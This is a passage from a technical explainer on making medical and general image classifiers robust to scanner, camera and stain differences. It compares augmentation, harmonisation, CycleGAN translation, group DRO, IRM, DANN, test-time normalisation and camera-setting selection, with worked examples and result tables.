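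*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) reports 1,260 experiments on the MIDOG22 collection, with each source of images held out in turn as the test set. Adding simple stain augmentation to ordinary training considerably improved the results. This is good evidence that stain augmentation helps on unfamiliar sources, where staining is often the main difference.

Developers can also combine these methods. *Adaptive Learning Strategies for Mitotic Figure Classification in MIDOG2025 Challenge* (2025) describes a program that identifies dividing cells. The program applies two stain-normalisation methods, flips, rotations and colour changes to each test patch, then averages the predictions. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad correction.

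Scanner harmonisation adjusts images, or measurements taken from them, so that different scanners give similar values. A simple version matches each scanner's average and spread to those of a reference scanner:

x′ = μ_ref + σ_ref · (x − μ_d) / σ_d

Here x is a value from scanner d, μ is an average and σ is a standard deviation. In the earlier example of a scanner that halved the contrast, tumour patches averaged 114 instead of 100. With equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, the formula turns 114 back into 100.

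The formula assumes that the scanners are used on similar patients. If one scanner's slides contain more tumours, they should be darker on average, and harmonisation will remove this real difference as though the scanner had caused it. Scanning the same slides on both machines avoids the problem.

Neither method restores lost detail, and both can leave traces of the device in the image. A network could still recognise the machine from the photoacoustic images after extensive correction. Both methods mainly help with unfamiliar devices. They can weaken a shortcut, but a developer should not assume they have removed it.

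### Translating pictures between cameras

A neural network can learn a more complicated correction. In *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on eye photographs from one brand of camera, A. For each other brand, they trained a network to make that brand's photographs look like brand A's, using unlabelled photographs from both.

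The translator G adds a correction to each photograph b from the new brand:

b_A = b + G(b)

A second translator, F, works in the opposite direction. Training balances three aims:

- A program called a discriminator should be unable to tell translated photographs from real ones of that brand.
- Translating a photograph to the other brand and back should restore it, so G(b) + F(b_A) should be close to zero.
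- A translator should leave photographs that already come from its target brand unchanged, so G(a) should be close to zero for a photograph a from brand A.

The classifier itself stays the same. The researchers measured its agreement with specialists' grades of diabetic retinopathy by weighted kappa, which was 0.877 on new brand A photographs. On the other brands it was:

| Brand | No translation | Yang and colleagues' translator | Ordinary CycleGAN translator |
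|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.782 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.852 | 0.790 |
| D | 0.737 | 0.781 | 0.754 |
| E | 0.796 | 0.804 | 0.729 |

Yang and colleagues' translator clearly helped with two brands, but made almost no difference with brand B and little with brand E. The ordinary translator made grading worse on brands C and E. Yang and colleagues think that limiting the size of the correction stops the translator from adding lesions that aren't there. Some corrections matter medically because a change in colour can make a classifier mistake dust for a small haemorrhage.

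The discriminator compares whole collections, so the mix of patients affects the translation too. If brand B's patients have more haemorrhages than brand A's, a translator can make the collections look more alike by removing haemorrhages. Each brand also needs its own translator, which took about 80 hours to train on four processors. The method addresses unfamiliar devices but gives the classifier no new evidence about a correlation between device and label.

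### Changing the training objective

A developer can also leave the images unchanged and change the training objective. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary empirical risk minimisation. Three of them show the main ideas.

**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) minimises the loss on the group where the classifier does worst:

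minimise over f: max over g of E[ L(y, f(x)) | group g ]

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss, so the result depends on how the groups are defined. In the earlier worked example, the device matches the label 90% of the time and the core feature is right 80% of the time. If each device is a group, the device rule is wrong 10% of the time in both groups and the core rule 20%, so group DRO selects the device rule. If each combination of device and label is a group, the device rule is wrong every time in two of the four groups, so the core rule does far better on the worst group.

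The method needs the device and label of every training image. It needs no data from a new site, which is why *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) used it on fewer than 1,300 CT scans from four centres. It addresses correlation shift, but it can't use groups missing from the training data, and a large network can bring the loss on a rare group to zero by memorising its images.

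**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) looks for features φ that relate to the label in the same way in every training environment, such as a hospital or a period of time. One final classifier w should be the best possible choice in all of them:

minimise over φ and w: R₁(w∘φ) + … + R_E(w∘φ)

subject to: w minimises R_e(w∘φ) in every environment e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘φ means applying w to the features. Implementations usually replace the strict condition with a penalty that grows when changing w would lower the loss in any environment.

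In the earlier simulation with a stable and an unstable feature, a classifier based on the unstable feature has to assign different probabilities in the two training environments, so IRM should keep the stable feature. If a device matched the label 90% of the time in every environment, IRM would have no basis for rejecting it.

Using each device as an environment in IRM can encourage a classifier to rely on the equipment. Suppose 90% of scanner A's patients and 10% of scanner B's have the disease. A positive core feature then means a 97% chance of disease on A but only 31% on B, so IRM would penalise a classifier that uses only the core feature. A classifier that also uses features identifying the scanner can give the right probability on both. IRM addresses correlation shift only when the link between device and label varies across the environments.

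**Domain-adversarial training**, often called DANN, tries to make the device unreadable from the features. A second classifier h predicts the device d from φ(x), while the main network learns to predict the label and make h fail:

minimise over φ and w: E[ L(y, w(φ(x))) ] − λ · min over h of E[ L(d, h(φ(x))) ]

The constant λ sets the weight given to hiding the device. A common implementation reverses the gradient from h before it reaches the earlier layers, so those layers change in ways that increase h's error. The program for finding dividing cells uses this method with scanner labels.

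DANN can help with unfamiliar devices if the features it keeps also work on them. It can do harm when disease is more common among one device's patients. With the same two scanners and a core feature that is right 80% of the time, the feature is positive for 74% of scanner A's patients and 26% of scanner B's. Guessing the scanner from this feature would be right 74% of the time, so DANN penalizes the network for using it. One variant avoids this penalty by comparing the devices separately within each class, but it requires class labels.

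*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns that DANN and similar methods often align a spurious attribute instead of the core feature. In its tests on images of birds, faces and coloured digits, some existing methods did worse than ordinary training. In Yang and colleagues' eye photographs, DANN raised kappa on brand B from 0.743 to 0.764 but lowered it on the other three brands.

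### How well ordinary training compares

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets to compare the methods under the same conditions. They called their testing software DomainBed. For each method and test source, they tried 20 combinations of training settings, and they repeated the whole study three times.

Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods and beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on styles left out of training, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. A larger network and good augmentation apparently accounted for much of the progress credited to specialised methods.

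This finding mostly concerns unfamiliar sources. In six of the seven datasets, the source changes how images look but probably reveals little about the label. Only Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, directly tests a correlation shift, because the link between colour and label changes from source to source. DomainBed therefore can't show conclusively whether group DRO or IRM helps with device shortcuts.

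A correlation shift also makes it harder to choose between trained networks, because networks that rely on the shortcut score well on validation images from the training sources. A method designed to avoid shortcuts can therefore fail because the developer selects a network that still uses them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test data, and suggests that spurious correlations in the validation set were the reason.

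Later methods have made modest gains on photographs. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 44.0% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| VLCS | 77.3% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8% | 52.9% | 53.7% |

TerraIncognita contains camera-trap pictures from different places, so it is the closest of the three datasets to a change of equipment. The new method and several of the strongest methods compared with it don't use information about each image's source.

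Work on other kinds of data was less encouraging. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations such as video and sound, and concluded that specialised methods offered only marginal improvements over ordinary training. There were exceptions, such as a method that raised accuracy at diagnosing motor faults from 69.9% to 78.2%. But the method that did best on kitchen videos did slightly worse than ordinary training on motor faults.

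*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that was significantly better overall than ordinary training. The study used motion-sensor data rather than still photographs, so it provides little direct evidence about the traces cameras leave in images.

Large pretrained encoders complicate the comparison further because their web training data may already include images like the supposedly unfamiliar test images, as Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. They also argue that forcing such an encoder to forget an image's source can discard useful information. They instead train the encoder to recognise the source better while separating that information from the features used for classification. This method improved on existing ones, particularly for datasets least like the training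 data.

### An adversarial layer for a finished encoder

Stojnić and colleagues applied the adversarial idea to encoders that other teams had already trained. They left each encoder unchanged and added a linear layer f, which turns an embedding x into a new one of the same length. They trained a second classifier, h, to predict JPEG settings from f(x).

To get training data, they recompressed ImageNet pictures at known settings. They then alternated between training h and training f, ten times in all. The loss for f, in simplified notation, is:

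−α · mean[ log s(f(x)·x/τ) ] − β · mean[ log(1 − s(f(x)·f(x′)/τ)) ] + γ · mean[ KL(u ‖ h(f(x))) ]

Here s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ sets the scale. The first term keeps each new embedding close to the original. The β term pushes apart the embeddings of pictures x and x′ that have the same JPEG setting. The last term penalises h's predictions for differing from u, the distribution that gives every setting the same probability. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term.

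The layer reduced sensitivity to other kinds of processing and to cameras as well, although it had trained only on JPEG settings. For a ResNet-50, it worked about as well as augmentation, and the two together usually worked better:

| Remedy | Accuracy | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
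| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The gaps are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between favourable and unfavourable arrangements of the traces. The remedies reduced the traces' influence but did not remove the traces. With both remedies, a classifier could still predict the JPEG setting from the embeddings 24.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% with neither and about 17% by chance.

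The layer's effect on accuracy for drawings, art and digitally altered photographs varied between encoders. Image-text encoders and a label-supervised ConvNeXt, which were the most sensitive to traces, improved the most. DINOv2, which was less sensitive, sometimes became less accurate. The layer may have removed useful detail from it while having little harmful sensitivity to correct.

The layer also made two categories easier to separate in a network trained on pictures in which each category had only one JPEG setting. Recompressing the pictures created the missing combinations of category and setting, so this result is consistent with the limit that applies when the two coincide completely. A developer can recompress pictures, but can't create the missing combinations for a scanner that is no longer available.

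### Adapting to images from the new device

Some remedies wait until the new device is in use. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each feature and divide by its standard deviation:

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

Batch normalization layers normally use a mean and standard deviation calculated from the training images. A developer can recalculate both from unlabelled images taken on the new device. This can correct a general change in brightness or contrast, but it can't restore lost detail.

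The correction can be wrong if the class balance changes. In the earlier brightness example, tumour patches averaged 100 and healthy ones 120, and a new scanner added 10 to both. If half of the new patches are tumours, as before, the overall average rises from 110 to 120, and subtracting the extra 10 restores the original 84% accuracy.

If only 10% of the new patches are tumours, the overall average is 128. The program subtracts 18 instead of 10, so healthy patches average 112, just above the threshold of 110, and the program calls 42% of them tumours. Its overall accuracy is 62%, compared with 93% without correction. The developer can avoid this by calculating the averages from a set with the same mix of patients as the training data, but choosing such a set may require labels.

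Retraining on a few labelled images from the new device is more flexible, and it worked well for the eye-scan program. It can teach the classifier how the object looks on the new device. It can also weaken a shortcut the classifier learned earlier, if that shortcut doesn't predict the label in the new images.

The new images need to include enough of both classes. If a hospital adds 50 scans from a new machine and 45 of them show disease, the new machine's trace predicts disease 90% of the time. Retraining may then create a shortcut the original classifier did not have. Compton and colleagues found that this can happen even when the added images come from the hospital where the classifier will be used.

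### Choosing camera settings for the model

When a poor exposure has lost detail, the camera can take another picture with different settings. Baek and colleagues found that choosing the best manual setting raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 51.4% to 83.8%. That is higher than the 79.1% that the much larger OpenCLIP-h reached with automatic exposure. The researchers used the correct answers to find the best setting, so 83.8% shows what is possible with ideal settings rather than what a camera could achieve by itself.

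No fixed camera setting is likely to work everywhere. With the same manual setting, turning the room lights on or off changed some networks' accuracy by as much as 18.2 percentage points.

Im and colleagues developed a method that needs no correct answers. It photographs a scene at several settings and scores each picture by how closely its features resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures:

S = −(1/L) · sum over layers of ( ‖μ_l − μ_ref,l‖² + ‖v_l − v_ref,l‖² )

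Here μ_l and v_l are the averages and variances of the features in layer l, "ref" marks the values for ImageNet, and L is the number of layers. The program keeps the pictures with the highest scores, makes several altered copies of each, discards the copies that give uncertain predictions, and takes a vote among the rest.

With 27 camera settings, the new method brought CLIP's accuracy to 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on Diverse, compared with 82.5% and 61.1% when only the most confident picture was chosen. With six settings, it reached 86.7% and 63.8%. Digitally altering the automatically exposed pictures was no substitute, since random changes of colour and brightness made all seven adaptation methods less accurate on ImageNet-ES.

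The method works best for scenes that stay still, because taking all 27 pictures required about 2.4 seconds per scene. It treats each scene separately, so a change in class balance doesn't directly affect its choice. The reference values could still lead to a poor choice if a subject is naturally much brighter or darker than most ImageNet pictures.

Better camera settings can help with unfamiliar exposures, but they don't remove a shortcut the classifier has learned. If a classifier associates dark pictures with disease, it might be most confident about the darkest picture, so a program that chooses settings by the classifier's confidence could make the shortcut's effect worse.

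### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Data needed | Shift addressed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced collection | Every class from every device | Correlation shift | Some combinations may be unavailable; discarding old images loses information |
| Augmentation | Training images only | Both, in part | Misses some real camera effects; can damage the core feature |
| Stain normalisation and harmonisation | Images from each source, or a reference | Mainly unfamiliar devices | Leaves traces; can remove real differences between patients |
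| Camera translation | Unlabelled images from both cameras | Unfamiliar devices | Can add or remove signs of disease |
| Group DRO | Device and label for every training image | Correlation shift | Can't use missing groups; large networks memorise rare ones |
| IRM | Labelled environments with different device-label links | Correlation shift | Keeps the shortcut if the link is the same everywhere |
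| DANN | Labelled training images and the device for each image | Mainly unfamiliar devices | Can discard the core feature when disease rates differ |
| Adversarial layer | Images reprocessed at known settings | Both, in part | Can harm encoders that were not very sensitive |
| New normalisation statistics | Unlabelled images from the new device | Unfamiliar devices | Mistakes a changed class balance for a device effect |
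| Retraining on new images | Labelled images of every class from the new device | Unfamiliar devices; correlation shift if balanced | An unbalanced sample can create a new shortcut |
| Camera control | Several pictures of the same scene | Unfamiliar settings | Unsuitable for fast-moving scenes; doesn't remove shortcuts |
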